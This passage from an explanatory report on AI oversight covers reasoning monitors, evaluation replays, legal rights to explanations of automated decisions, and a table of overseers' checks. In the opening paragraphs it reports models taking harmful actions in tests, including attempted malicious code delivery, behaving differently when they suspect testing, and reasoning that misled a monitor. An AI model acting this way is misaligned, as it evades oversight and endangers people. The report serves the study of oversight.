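The reasoning could also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tried new monitors that read reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents but missed the PyPI incident because they relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Filters that Anthropic normally applies to its released models, but had switched off for these tests, would have blocked all three incidents. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI responded to its own incident with tighter controls on internet access and monitoring during tests. The controls on internet access work whether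 or not a model's reasoning is honest.

A simulated replay has its own weakness, because a model that calls its surroundings simulated is correct. In a larger test with 100 scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra described its results as fabricated in 89% of runs, and they left the model out of their main analysis of the replays. Newer Claude models attacked less in that test but more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

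Results also depend on the scenario. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of UK AISI's runs, while Anthropic reported that the same model took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of its simulations. The two tests used different scenarios and different definitions of harm, so neither figure shows how the model behaves in general.

### Legal duties to give reasons

People affected by a decision can rarely rerun the model behind it, so they depend on the reasons a company gives them. Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The requirement remains in force in 2026 and applies whatever method the lender uses. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors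 "actually considered or scored", and lenders may not omit a principal reason, even if an applicant would find it puzzling.

The lender must give the reasons it actually used, but it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary accepts several methods of choosing which reasons to give. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified. Suppose those people averaged 40 points for credit history and 30 for income, and the applicant scored 15 and 25. The shortfalls are 25 and 5 points, so the lender lists credit history first.

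This works for a scorecard that adds up points. A language model has no such points, so a lender would need to use an attribution method or rerun the model, with the limits that earlier experiments revealed. A lender that copied the model's own explanation into its letter could unknowingly omit a principal reason.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects them. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation must therefore be understandable, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to identify the factors that changed the model's output. According to a recital, the explanation should also help people exercise their rights. A court could therefore decide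 that a false reason isn't meaningful, but the Act sets no test for detecting false reasons.

The insurer from earlier could explain that a model recommended refusal, that an officer approved it and that the policy excludes slow leaks. This explanation would be true and clear, but it would leave out the postcode. The claimant probably couldn't use Article 86 anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes life and health insurance but not home insurance.

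The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so it is debatable whether the postponement applies to it. But the right depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk, so people may have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

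An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, goes further for fully automated decisions. In a 2025 case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. It suggested that a company might satisfy this requirement by telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result, which the company can measure by rerunning the system with the changed data.

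### Checks available at each level of access

| Access | What an overseer can do | Main limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Check the answer against the evidence | Can't tell which evidence changed the answer | Time and knowledge of the subject |
| Summary of the reasoning | Look for stated errors or improper reasons | The summary may omit what the reasoning contained | Little extra reading |
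| Raw reasoning | Search for plans, doubts and improper reasons | Some influences never appear in the text, and false arguments can persuade the reader | Long texts, false alarms and the developer's permission |
| Reruns with changed input | Test whether a chosen fact changes the answer | Misses facts that nobody thinks to change | Many runs and, for agents, a realistic simulation |
| Model internals | Look for information that the text omits, and change it | Researchers often can't be sure what a pattern means | Specialists and access to the model's weights |

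An overseer can use a later level without having every earlier one. Reruns only involve submitting inputs and reading final answers, so a company that pays to use a model can often run them without seeing any raw reasoning. The insurer could take 200 old claims, swap each postcode for one from another town and compare the decisions. It should also rerun the unaltered claims, because some decisions will change by chance. The check would take 400 model runs.

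Testing an agent takes much more work. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 225 replays per model, each up to 50 turns long, and needed one AI system to simulate the environment and another to classify the results. They also had to work with sensitive records of real people, which only a few researchers could read in full.

Raw reasoning helps a tester decide what to change. UK AISI's investigators chose to test the maintainer's identity because Mythos 5 had written about "personas". They describe the reasoning as crucial to understanding the incident. The insurer's model never mentions the postcode, so the insurer would need another reason to suspect the postcode or would have to change every field in the file.

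Examining a model's internals might reveal an influence that nobody thought to test, but the evidence is often hard to interpret. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations, but the results only weakly suggested that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state or were more confident than that state. An insurer that rents a closed model can't examine its activations.
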